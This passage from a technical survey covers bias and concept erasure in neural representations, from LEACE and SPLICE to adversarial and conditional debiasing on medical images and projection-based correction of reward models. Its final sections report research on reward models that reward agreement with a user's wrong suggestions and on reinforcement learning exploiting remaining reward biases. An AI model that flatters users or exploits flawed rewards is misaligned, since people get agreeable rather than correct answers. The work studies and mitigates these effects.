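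To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers have also deleted the feature and checked whether accuracy drops. Amnesic probing, a method from 2020, does this with INLP. The experiments with clean classifiers undermine this test, because accuracy fell after INLP even though the classifiers had never used the bias. The drop may only reflect damage to the task features.

To test directly whether a model uses the bias feature, researchers can change that feature and hold everything else fixed, as the synthetic dataset allows, or compare accuracy on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples. Testing whether the feature can be recovered from the representation is still important when other people will train new models on that representation, because the new models may use information that the original model did not use.

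### Erasure in a single step

Some of INLP's problems come from repeating the projection. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one projection along the difference between the two groups' averages protects against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbs the relations between words less. INLP deletes a probe's direction, which is generally not the difference between the averages, so the averages stay unequal and another linear probe can succeed.

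The oblique projection in *LEACE* is a refinement of this step:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average representation. The matrix W rescales the data to spread equally in all directions, P isolates the part in which the groups' averages differ, and W⁺ converts that part back to the original scale. Subtracting the result from the original representation gives every group the same average.

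With k groups, LEACE removes at most k − 1 directions. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, it removed 17. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a linear probe could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. Because LEACE removes so few directions in a single step, it cannot reduce the whole representation to zero, as INLP's repeated projections can.

But LEACE does not correct the tilt. If most surgeons are men, the difference between the average man and the average woman includes a difference in profession, and the formula deletes the profession difference along with the gender difference, as with the cows and camels. LEACE makes the smallest change to the representation as a whole, but that change is not necessarily the one that harms the task least.

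The guarantee applies to all the data used to fit the projection taken together and does not cover each profession separately. On the biographies, erasure lowered the existing profession classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and its gap between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, undoing nearly two thirds of the reduction even though the guarantee still held.

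Nonlinear classifiers can recover far more of the bias than linear ones after LEACE. He and colleagues applied LEACE to photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones, with one attribute as the task and the other as the bias. They measured recovery by how often a classifier ranks a random image with the bias feature above a random image without it, so chance is 0.5. On new images, linear classifiers averaged 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the encoder, and small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90.

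### Preserving the task

Two recent methods change what a linear projection has to preserve. The version of LEACE by He and colleagues equalises the groups' averages within each task class, so it can keep the overall difference due to the task. With two classes, it deletes at most two directions. They tested it on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the task and a chest tube, used to treat it, as the bias. On the same ranking measure, a linear classifier for the collapsed lung scored 0.907 before erasure, 0.731 after ordinary LEACE and 0.865 after the new version. Within each class, the best attack could still detect chest tubes about equally well after either method, with average scores of 0.77.

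Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, keep LEACE's overall guarantee but add a constraint. Their projection P, called SPLICE, must satisfy

P Cov(x, z) = 0 and P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

where z is the bias label and y the task label. The first equation removes the linear signal for the bias. The second keeps the linear signal for the task exactly as it was, and it is possible only if the two signals do not lie in the same direction.

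Holstege and colleagues prove that SPLICE and LEACE lead to identical predictions if someone retrains a linear final layer without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Both delete the same direction, and the new layer can undo any other difference between them. SPLICE can help when the final layer stays fixed, as it usually does in a large language model, or is retrained with regularisation.

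They tested the first of these cases on Llama models completing sentences about people in various jobs. They wanted the models to stop assuming that a plumber is "he" but still know that a waitress is "she". They estimated the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a job's stereotype or factual score rises by one unit, so a value of 1 means no effect.

| Model and projection | Effect of stereotype | Effect of factual gender |
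|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, none | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B, LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B, SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, none | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B, LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B, SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both methods nearly eliminate the effect of the stereotype, and SPLICE keeps more of the factual effect. In Llama 2, SPLICE strengthens the factual effect beyond its original size, so preserving the covariance can still change the model's behaviour. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLICE sometimes fails when they apply it to middle layers. The conflict that He and colleagues proved applies to SPLICE too, so when task and bias are associated, some linear trace of the bias remains within at least one class.

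### Erasure against nonlinear classifiers

*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can protect a representation against every nonlinear classifier without destroying it, unless the data-generating process is known in detail. In the worst case, the representation could store the bias feature in encrypted form. Nonlinear erasure methods therefore aim to defeat the classifiers people are likely to train.

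*Shielded Representations* (2023) adapts INLP by replacing the linear probe with a neural network. The network's gradient at each text sets the direction of that text's edit, so the method doesn't delete the same dimension from every representation. The paper presents this as a solution to the shrinkage that Kumar and colleagues describe.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* presents LEOPARD, which uses a single linear projection to try to match the groups' whole distributions, whereas LEACE only makes their averages equal. The designer chooses how many dimensions to keep. The best version applies a form of LEACE first, because the matching step has trouble with strong linear signals.

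*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* compares it on the biographies with FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods that train neural networks to rearrange the representations. None of the three uses the profession labels. Small neural networks then try to recover gender and predict profession:

| Method | Gender recovered | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
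| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

All three methods bring the recovery of gender close to the guessing rate, but they also make profession harder to predict. Even the best compromise loses 14.5 points of profession accuracy, compared with about two for LEACE, whose guarantee covers linear classifiers. On tweets with equal numbers of each race and sentiment, FaRM and KRaM reduce the recovery of race from 88.0% to 53.7% and lose only 1.9 points of sentiment accuracy. The link between gender and profession in the biographies probably accounts for much of the difference.

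In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) change the representation in small steps and record how much task information remains as the bias becomes harder to recover. Their method keeps more task information than earlier methods for the same degree of erasure. Less is also lost with representations from more capable models, which separate the unwanted attribute from the rest more cleanly even before erasure.

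## Recorded confounders in medical images

A hospital usually records a patient's age and sex along with each image, and often the scanner that produced it. A designer who suspects that one of these attributes is a bias feature can train the adversary to predict its recorded value, without needing a bias extractor. Strictly, a confounder influences both the image and the diagnosis, as age does in Alzheimer's disease, but researchers in medical imaging often also use the word for an attribute that is only correlated with the diagnosis in the training data.

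Even when the attribute is recorded perfectly, the designer must choose whether to make the representation independent of it overall or, as the proof by He and colleagues suggests, within each diagnosis.

### Mutual information with a recorded attribute

The method comes from work on coloured digits and ordinary photographs. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, measured bias by mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another. Their network minimises

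L_task + λ I(b; h), where I(b; h) = H(b) − H(b | h)

Here b is the bias feature, h the representation and H the entropy. If b is one of eight equally common colours, H(b) is 3 bits. If h narrows the colour to two equally likely options, H(b | h) is 1 bit, so the mutual information is 2 bits. H(b) depends only on the data, so training can lower the mutual information only by raising H(b | h).

Nobody can compute H(b | h) exactly for a neural network. Kim and colleagues estimate it from the probabilities Q that an adversary gives to each colour. The encoder then minimises

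L_task + λ E[log Q(b̃ | h)] − μ L_adv

where b̃ is a colour drawn from Q, and μ is a second weight. The last term is ordinary gradient reversal. The middle term, like the entropy term that Ramakrishnan and colleagues used, favours an adversary that is unsure over one that is confidently wrong.

In the digit experiment, each digit had its own average colour in training, with random variation around it. Less variation made colour a more reliable clue to the digit in training. Each test digit had one of the ten average colours, chosen at random. A program computed the colour labels from the pixels, so nobody had to annotate them. Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation*, list the published accuracies beside results from their own networks.

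| Training | Spread 0.02 | Spread 0.03 | Spread 0.04 | Spread 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (Ragonesi and colleagues) | 47.6% | 66.4% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| Adversary (Kim and colleagues) | 81.8% | 91.1% | 93.6% | 95.5% |
| MINE penalty (Ragonesi and colleagues) | 86.4% | 95.9% | 97.5% | 98.2% |

MINE, the mutual information neural estimator, replaces the adversary with a network T that scores pairs of representation and bias label. It relies on the inequality

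I(b; h) ≥ E[T(h, b)] − log E[exp T(h, b′)]

where b′ is a label from a shuffled list. Training T to raise the right-hand side brings it closer to the true value, and the encoder then lowers it. Ragonesi and colleagues update T 80 times before each update of the encoder. They argue that an adversary can't be trained so thoroughly, because its gradients would become too small to guide the encoder. They also choose λ without unbiased validation images, by taking the highest value at which the network still fits the training data and the estimated information falls.

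Gains were smaller on photographs of celebrities. Kim and colleagues trained a network to recognise gender from women under 30 and men aged 40 or over, with age as the bias feature. Removing age information raised accuracy on a test set without this link from 84.4% to 86.7%. When the network predicted age instead, with gender as the bias feature, accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 77.4%. Kim and colleagues suspect that age and gender are not fully independent features of a face, so removing one also removes useful information about the other. They conclude that a designer has to understand a bias before removing it.

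### A benchmark on X-rays and retinal scans

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared an adversary with several alternatives on three datasets:

- In chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, the task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the bias feature was the patient's sex.
- In cross-sectional scans of the retina, the task was to detect drusen, which are deposits under the retina. The bias feature was an artificial filter that imitates noise from image acquisition.
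- In handwritten digits, the task was to separate 0–4 from 5–9, and the bias feature was the thickness of the strokes.

None of these is a real difference between scanners, though the filter simulates one. Müller and Berens selected training images so that 95% were bias-aligned and both values of each label were about equally common. They tested the networks on a balanced set, to measure unbiased performance, and on an inverted set, in which 95% of the images were bias-conflicting.

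The simplest remedy was rebalancing, which repeats images from the rare combinations of diagnosis and bias. The adversary used gradient reversal. The other methods split the encoder's output into two halves, one for the diagnosis and one for the bias feature, and penalised dependence between them. The three penalties were MINE, distance correlation and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Distance correlation, like HSIC, compares how far apart pairs of images are in each half and is zero only if the halves are independent. MMD measures how much two distributions differ.

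The first three result columns give the percent chance that the network ranks a random image with the disease above one without it, so guessing scores 50. The fourth shows how often a new classifier recovered the patient's sex from the part of the representation used for diagnosis.

| Method | Effusion, balanced | Effusion, inverted | Drusen, inverted | Sex recovered | Training time on X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
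| Plain | 79 | 46 | 74 | 85% | 6 min |
| Rebalancing | 88 | 84 | 90 | 67% | 2 min |
| Adversary | 83 | 64 | 93 | 69% | 19 min |
| Adversary, rebalancing | 85 | 72 | 92 | 61% | 8 min |
| Distance correlation | 79 | 49 | 88 | 76% | 14 min |
| Distance correlation, rebalancing | 88 | 85 | 98 | 54% | 3 min |
| MINE | 88 | 85 | 97 | 52% | 52 min |
| MINE, rebalancing | 86 | 84 | 97 | 50% | 23 min |
| MMD | 74 | 49 | 82 | 82% | 5 min |
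| MMD, rebalancing | 82 | 77 | 93 | 60% | 1 min |

Distance correlation with rebalancing was the most consistent method and was first or level with the best on all three datasets, but on the X-rays it barely improved on rebalancing alone. Its one-point lead on the inverted images is far smaller than the four to five points of variation between runs. The distance correlation penalty did hide the patient's sex better, and it helped more on the retinal scans.

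The adversary did better than plain training but much worse than rebalancing on the X-rays. The labels needed to train an adversary can also be used to rebalance, so this is a serious argument against using the adversary alone. MINE did well without rebalancing, but on the digits it took 501 minutes to converge, compared with three for distance correlation with rebalancing.

MMD left the most bias in the representation in several tests. With rebalancing, a new classifier recovered stroke thickness from the task half 98% of the time, compared with 80% after plain training. Müller and Berens suspect that MMD is sensitive to how the features are distributed. More fundamentally, MMD does not measure dependence between the two halves, and would be zero even if they were exact copies of each other.

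How much all these methods helped depended on how strong the bias was. On the digits, none helped substantially until more than 85% of the examples were bias-aligned. On the X-rays, several already helped at 70% to 85%, while the adversary without rebalancing got worse above 90%.

Such strong links occur in practice. Müller and Berens cite a widely used collection of COVID-19 X-rays in which nearly all the positive cases came from one source. Networks trained on it relied on markers and image borders, and could switch to another such cue when one was removed. The benchmark tests only whether a method can remove a single known bias.

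### Attributes that stay recoverable

*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) uses an adversary on gene-expression data instead of images. The network predicts the age of mice, and the adversary is trained to recover each animal's sex, the tissue, the sequencing platform and the dataset from the representation. Each training step updates the adversary five times and the encoder twice, to keep the adversary strong.

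The adversary's predictions became less accurate during training, but a new linear classifier that Paul and colleagues fitted to the finished representation still recovered all four attributes better than chance. Stronger adversarial training usually reduced this recovery, though not steadily. In a dataset with several tissues, moderate strength made the prediction errors more even across tissues, but excessive strength made them less even again.

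Elazar and Goldberg had seen the same thing in tweets. One explanation is that the adversary is weak or lags behind the encoder. Paul and colleagues add that an attribute may be correlated with age, in which case a model that predicts age correctly will unavoidably retain some information about the attribute.

### Why outright independence costs accuracy

A small example with a disease and two scanners shows how large the cost can be. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 images and knows exactly which scanner produced each one:

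| | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 400 | 100 |
| Healthy | 100 | 400 |

If 80% of the patients on scanner A and 20% of those on scanner B are sick, a perfect classifier labels the same percentages as sick. Guessing scanner A for every patient labeled sick and scanner B for everyone else would then be right 80% of the time. The classifier therefore fails a test that requires its predictions to be unconditionally independent of the scanner, even though it doesn't use the scanner to make them.

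To pass, a classifier must call the same share of patients sick on both scanners. If that share is q, it makes at least |400 − 500q| mistakes on scanner A and at least |100 − 500q| on scanner B. For any q between 0.2 and 0.8 these add up to 300, and outside that range they add up to more. The accuracy can't exceed 70%. In general,

accuracy ≤ 1 − w |p_A − p_B|

where p_A and p_B are the shares of patients with the disease on each scanner, and w is the share of all patients examined on the less-used scanner. The limit is below 100% whenever disease and scanner are correlated, however well the hospital recorded the scanner.

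The classifier that reaches 70% is also unfair to patients. With q = 0.5, it misses 150 of the sick patients on scanner A and wrongly flags 150 healthy ones on scanner B:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Called sick on A and B | Sick patients detected on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 80% and 20% | 100% and 100% |
| Equal shares, q = 0.5 | 70% | 50% and 50% | 62.5% and 100% |
| Follows the scanner | 80% | 100% and 0% | 100% and 0% |

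Patients with the same disease now have different chances of detection because of the scanner, which is what the designer set out to prevent. Suppose the classifier had to treat them alike, calling sick patients sick with probability a and healthy ones with probability c, whichever scanner they used. Equal shares would then require

0.8a + 0.2c = 0.2a + 0.8c

which holds only if a = c. The classifier would have to ignore the disease.

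Requiring independence within each diagnosis avoids this. A sick patient must have the same chance of a positive result on either scanner, and likewise for a healthy patient. The perfect classifier meets this requirement, but the one that follows the scanner does not.

Rebalancing also removes the conflict. If each of the 200 images in the rare combinations appears four times, every cell of the first table contains 400 images. A perfect classifier then labels half the patients on each scanner sick, so it passes both tests. Without rebalancing, full independence from the bias feature would have limited training accuracy to 55% in Müller and Berens's training sets. This limit probably explains much of the jump from 49 to 85 when they added rebalancing to distance correlation on the inverted X-rays. However, MINE reached 85 without rebalancing, so the conflict does not make every outright penalty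 fail. In practice λ is finite, and a network can stop well short of full independence.

### Conditional adversarial debiasing

Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, prove a similar result for continuous quantities. They assume that a signal s determines the label, y = ζs, and that in the training data the bias feature depends partly on the same signal:

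b = α₁s + α₂n

where n is unrelated noise. A perfect classifier outputs F = y, so

Cov(F, b) = ζα₁ Var(s)

This covariance is zero only if the data are unbiased (α₁ = 0), the signal never varies, or the label does not depend on the signal. Penalizing it therefore rewards a network for weakening the link between its outputs and the signal. A test for dependence given the label first subtracts from F and b whatever y can explain. For the perfect classifier, F equals y, so nothing remains of F, the remaining covariance is zero, and the classifier incurs no penalty.

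Reimers and colleagues turned this into three penalties, based on mutual information, HSIC and the largest correlation between any function of the representation and any function of the bias. They tested each with and without conditioning on the label. The images were tiny crosses and squares. In training, every cross was green and every square violet, but in the test, shape and colour were independent. The network had to learn shape in one task and colour in the other. Without a penalty, it scored 81.9% on shape and 79.1% on colour.

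| Penalty | Shape, outright | Shape, given the label | Colour, outright | Colour, given the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 58.3% | 84.0% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| HSIC | 74.4% | 84.6% | 59.0% | 86.8% |
| Largest correlation | 75.7% | 85.4% | 80.7% | 86.7% |

Conditioning helps in all six comparisons. Four earlier adversarial methods scored between 73.6% and 77.1% on shape and between 75.0% and 83.7% on colour. Reimers and colleagues tuned their own methods on unbiased validation images but ran the earlier ones with published settings, so the gap between their methods and the earlier ones is less reliable.

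One of those earlier methods already gives the adversary the true label along with the representation. In theory, this trains the representation to be independent of the bias feature within each class, but the method scored only 74.7% and 75.0%. The dataset is difficult for any such method because the label almost determines the bias feature, and a conditional penalty can act only on the variation that remains within a class.

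A test on photographs of cats and dogs used fur colour as the bias feature and included weaker links between fur colour and species. When 10% of the dogs and 90% of the cats had dark fur, unbiased accuracy was 80.0% with plain training, 75.9% with outright HSIC and 80.1% with conditional HSIC. When the shares were reversed, the scores were 77.3%, 75.7% and 79.1%. Conditional HSIC beat the outright version at every level of bias, and the gap tended to grow as the bias became stronger. It never beat plain training by more than two points, so most of its advantage over the outright version came from avoiding that version's loss of accuracy. It gave no clear benefit when fur colour and species matched perfectly.

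### Conditional distance correlation

Many recorded attributes, such as age, are continuous, and so are some medical targets. Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2026), in *DISCO*, use a penalty that handles both. The network minimises

L_task + λ dCor²(ŷ, b | y)

where ŷ is its prediction and dCor is distance correlation. The penalty works as follows:

1. For every pair of examples in a minibatch, compute the distance between their predictions and the distance between their bias values.
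2. Choose a reference example, and give more weight to examples whose labels are close to its label.
3. Subtract weighted averages from both sets of distances, so that pairs that are unusually far apart have positive values.
4. Multiply the two sets pair by pair, take the weighted average and scale it to lie between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat for other reference examples and average the results.

If patients with the same diagnosis but very different ages tend to receive very different predictions, the products are positive and the penalty rises. Using all n examples as references would normally require a table of n³ numbers, or nearly 17 million for a minibatch of 256. The DISCO_m version uses only a fifth of the examples as references, while sDISCO uses all of them but rearranges the sums to need only tables of n² numbers.

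Kavak and colleagues compared these methods with an adversary that does not receive the label, and with HSCIC, a conditional form of HSIC. The first two datasets have continuous targets, and their scores are the percentage of variation the predictions explain. The last row shows accuracy on the worst-performing group, and the remaining rows show average accuracy across classes.

| Task and bias feature | Plain | Adversary | HSCIC | DISCO_m | sDISCO |
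|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical position of a shape, horizontal position | 41.7 | 46.7 | 56.8 | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Brightness of one blob, brightness of another | 28.1 | 64.7 | 47.0 | 75.9 | 75.1 |
| Direction of a face, direction of the light | 60.7 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 80.4 | 77.0 |
| Sex, skin tone | 74.4 | 84.6 | 74.8 | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| Type of bird, background | 73.0 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 86.7 | 87.4 |
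| Relation between two sentences, negation | 61.6 | 35.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 76.0 |

Both versions of DISCO outperform the adversary on all six datasets. The margin is large when the target or bias is continuous and mostly small on the photographs with two classes. Conditioning on the label cannot fully explain the margin, because HSCIC also conditions on the label and does worse than the adversary on two datasets. DISCO also differs from the adversary in acting on the prediction rather than the representation.

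Kavak and colleagues also tested both methods on the artificial shapes by moving each shape horizontally, keeping everything else fixed, and recording the average change in the prediction. The average change was 0.084 for the adversary and 0.058 for sDISCO, both small compared with the target's standard deviation of 0.2. They then moved the shapes vertically, which should change the prediction. The adversary's predictions explained 48% of the variation and sDISCO's explained 72%. The adversary removed much of the bias but also lost much of its ability to do the task, as the argument about outright independence would suggest.

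DISCO needs some examples of every bias value for every label, because it detects nothing when the bias feature is constant within each class. It also lets the network's inner layers keep information about the bias, so a hospital that shared those representations could still reveal a patient's sex or age. None of the six datasets is medical, and Müller and Berens did not test a penalty that conditions on the diagnosis.

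Conditioning on the diagnosis avoids any loss of accuracy only for a perfect classifier. When a scan is ambiguous, a patient's age may be real evidence about the disease, but a classifier whose predictions must be independent of age given the diagnosis cannot use it. Reimers and colleagues' proof excludes such cases by assuming that the bias feature and the label are unrelated wherever the classifier will be used. Kavak and colleagues let the designer leave an attribute out of the penalty if its effect on the image is stable and relevant to the task. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide which attributes qualify.

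## Length, hedging and position in reward models

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers, so that developers can train the language model to give better ones. They usually build it from another language model by replacing the final layer with a reward head, which outputs a single number r. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, using people's judgments of which answer is better. The loss for each pair is

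−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where σ is the sigmoid function, so the loss is low when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its starting point. In the usual setup, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀ · exp(r/β)

where π₀ is the answer's starting probability and β sets how strongly training discourages change. Even a small bias in r can therefore have a large effect. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at first, but the longer one scores 0.1 higher. With β = 0.05, training makes the longer answer e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the shorter one.

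Length is the best-known bias feature in reward models. Annotators favour informative answers, which are usually longer (Li, Cheng and colleagues, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, 2025). A reward model can then learn to score answers by their length instead of by how informative they are.

### A direction from matched pairs

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, use projection to remove biases from finished reward models. They start from pairs of answers that differ only in the bias feature. For hedging, one answer in each pair begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", and the other begins "The answer is". Both then give the same answer to the same question. The method has three steps:

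1. Run both answers through the reward model and record h, the final layer's vector at the last token, just before the reward head.
2. Subtract the average h of the direct answers from the average h of the hedged ones, and scale the difference to length 1. This gives the direction p.
3. For every new answer, compute h′ = h − α(pᵀh)p and pass h′ to the reward head.

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary projection. To remove several directions, Fein and colleagues first make them perpendicular to one another, then subtract the component along each one.

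Matching the pairs helps avoid the tilt seen in the cows and camels example. Both averages cover the same questions and answers, so differences in subject and correctness cancel out.

If the reward head is linear with weights w, the projection changes the reward to

r′ = r − α(pᵀh)(wᵀp)

The last factor, wᵀp, is positive if the head rewards the bias feature and negative if it penalises it. For an answer with pᵀh = 3, the correction lowers the reward by 0.6 if wᵀp = 0.2 and raises it by 0.6 if wᵀp = −0.2. The same formula can therefore correct a reward model that favours long answers or one that penalises them.

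### Long answers to school mathematics

Fein and colleagues tested both kinds of length bias on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They had a language model solve each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The model then rewrote the correct solution to an average of 477 words without changing the answer. They used the short and long correct solutions as the pairs for p.

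The table shows the share of problems on which each reward model scored the correct solution higher than the incorrect one. Padding should not change this share. DeBERTa is an older model, and the other four are recent.

| Reward model | Short correct solution, before | Short correct solution, after | Long correct solution, before | Long correct solution, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
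| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa does no better than chance when the solutions have similar lengths, but gets 84% right when the correct one is much longer. Projection removes this spurious gain. The newer models instead penalise long correct solutions. Their developers curated the training data to eliminate a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. Projection recovers 70% to 80% of the lost accuracy in three of these models, but its effect on Skywork-Llama-8B is not statistically significant.

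The rewritten solutions also contain more explanation and context, so p probably captures a padded style as well as length.

### Hedging and stated confidence

A reward model that can identify the correct answer should score a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. Fein and colleagues tested this on four question sets covering knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with individual models losing between 9.4 and 30.6 points. After projection, the change ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

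Projection removed Skywork-Llama-8B's general penalty for hedging, but left a preference between direct and hedged answers that partly tracked the model's accuracy. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the model originally scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged version nearly every time. After projection, it did so 65% of the time on questions it had ranked correctly and 34% of the time on the others.

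However, the direct version should win whenever the model can reliably answer the question. After projection, it won only 56% to 77% of these comparisons across all models and datasets, whereas the newer models had mostly scored above 90% before. Projection therefore removes some unfair penalties on hedging but adds unfair penalties on direct answers.

A related test added a confidence rating of "low", "medium" or "high" to each answer. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the rating that earned the highest reward and whether the reward model had chosen the correct answer. Full projection raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B and from 0.27 to 0.10 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. With α = 0.5, it rose slightly for both Llama models. The confidence directions evidently contained useful information, so a designer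 would need to tune α for each model.

### Position

Fein and colleagues also moved the correct option among positions A to D in multiple-choice questions. If position doesn't matter, accuracy should be the same in all four. DeBERTa's accuracy on mathematics had a standard deviation of 27.7 points across the positions, which projection reduced to 4.3. The newer models had deviations of 0.8 to 17.2 points, depending on the dataset, and projection never lowered these by more than 2.9.

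When the options appeared in a sentence instead, DeBERTa favoured the last one, and the newer models generally favoured the first. Skywork-Llama-8B was 24.3 points more accurate on mathematics when the correct option came first. Projection reduced this gap only to 19.1 points.

### Tests on other data

A correction fitted to narrow examples could make the reward model less accurate on other tasks. Fein and colleagues checked for this with RewardBench 2, a benchmark that includes chat, reasoning and safety. Mean accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when they combined the length, position and hedging corrections, and no model lost more than 2.3 points from any correction. Their formal test ruled out only losses of five points or more, about the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard, but the measured losses were much smaller.

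On the same data, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa. It rose slightly for the newer models, for example from 0.37 to 0.44 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues interpret the rise as undoing the overcorrection seen in mathematics. But these models already tended to give longer answers higher rewards on RewardBench 2, so the rise is an improvement only if the longer answers there deserved even higher rewards.

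As a check on the hedging correction, GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty expressed by each answer in 257 pairs where projection had reversed the reward model's choice. On a scale from 1 to 10, the newly favoured answers averaged 3.29 and the others 2.40.

The test closest to actual use was best-of-64 selection, in which a language model writes 64 answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one. On mathematics problems, projection lowered the average absolute correlation between reward and length among answers to the same problem from 0.076 to 0.007. The accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole gain came from DeBERTa, and none of the other models changed by more than 0.2 points.

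On the general instructions in AlpacaEval, the same correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. In comparisons adjusted for length, the answers chosen after projection beat those chosen before it more than half the time for four of the five models, but only 46% of the time for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues fitted new directions for this test, using the longest and shortest answers to each prompt. These answers were not matched for quality, so the projection may also have removed some information about quality.

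### Agreement with the user and familiar style

Projection failed on sycophancy, here the tendency to reward answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to each question and fitted p to the difference between agreeing and disagreeing. Before projection, the reward models rewarded agreement with a wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise got right.

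Projection can also reduce agreement when the user is right. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, it lowered Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also lowered helpful agreement, the share of the model's own mistakes that correct suggestions corrected, from 57.0% to 16.8%. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on mathematics, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, while helpful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

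The second resistant bias concerns writing style. Fein and colleagues calculated how probable each answer was under one language model compared with a panel of nine others. This relative probability should not affect the reward, but its correlation with reward averaged 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value. The strongest correlation was 0.37, between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's rewards and relative probability under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Fein and colleagues argue that projecting out a single direction cannot remove this bias because style is mixed with content in ways that vary between prompts.

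They supported the distinction between simple and complex biases with one round of INLP on the last hidden states. For each linear classifier, the table shows the range of AUC across the five reward models. AUC is the ranking measure also used in the tests of LEACE, and chance is 0.5.

| Property | First classifier | After one deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.837–1.000 | 0.509–0.770 |
| Hedging | 0.812–1.000 | 0.516–0.561 |
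| Position | 0.642–0.935 | 0.511–0.539 |
| Sycophancy | 0.491–0.771 | 0.378–0.534 |
| Style | 0.659–0.850 | 0.534–0.621 |

The sycophancy classifier had to separate agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with correct ones. Its low scores help explain why projection removed both kinds of agreement, but they do not show whether agreement itself has a single direction. The results for style also overlap with those for length and position, so this test alone would not justify calling style complex. A large fall in AUC does not guarantee a fairer reward either. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, one deletion reduced the AUC for position from 0.935 to 0.524, yet projection barely changed the model's position bias on multiple-choice questions.

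*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) addresses sycophancy with a reward model built from the criteria in a written rubric. Each criterion has a coefficient that the designer can inspect. When the reward model was fitted to preferences from a Gemma model, the sycophancy coefficient was positive, even though the constitution guiding those preferences discouraged sycophancy. The designer can prevent this by allowing only zero or negative coefficients for undesirable behaviour. Penalising sycophancy in this way made the reward less sensitive to the user's stated opinion.

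### Pressure on the remaining biases

Removing one bias from a reward model leaves the others in place, and reinforcement learning may then exploit them more heavily. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can happen even when the correction passes every test of the reward model itself.

Suppose a reward model favours both length and a confident tone. If these features are normally distributed among the language model's starting answers, training moves their averages by

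Σg/β

where g lists the reward for one unit of each feature and Σ is the features' covariance matrix. Take β = 1 and measure both features in standard deviations. The table compares a language model whose longer answers tend to be less confident with one in which the two features are unrelated.

| Correlation of length and confidence | Reward for length | Reward for confidence | Change in length | Change in confidence |
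|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

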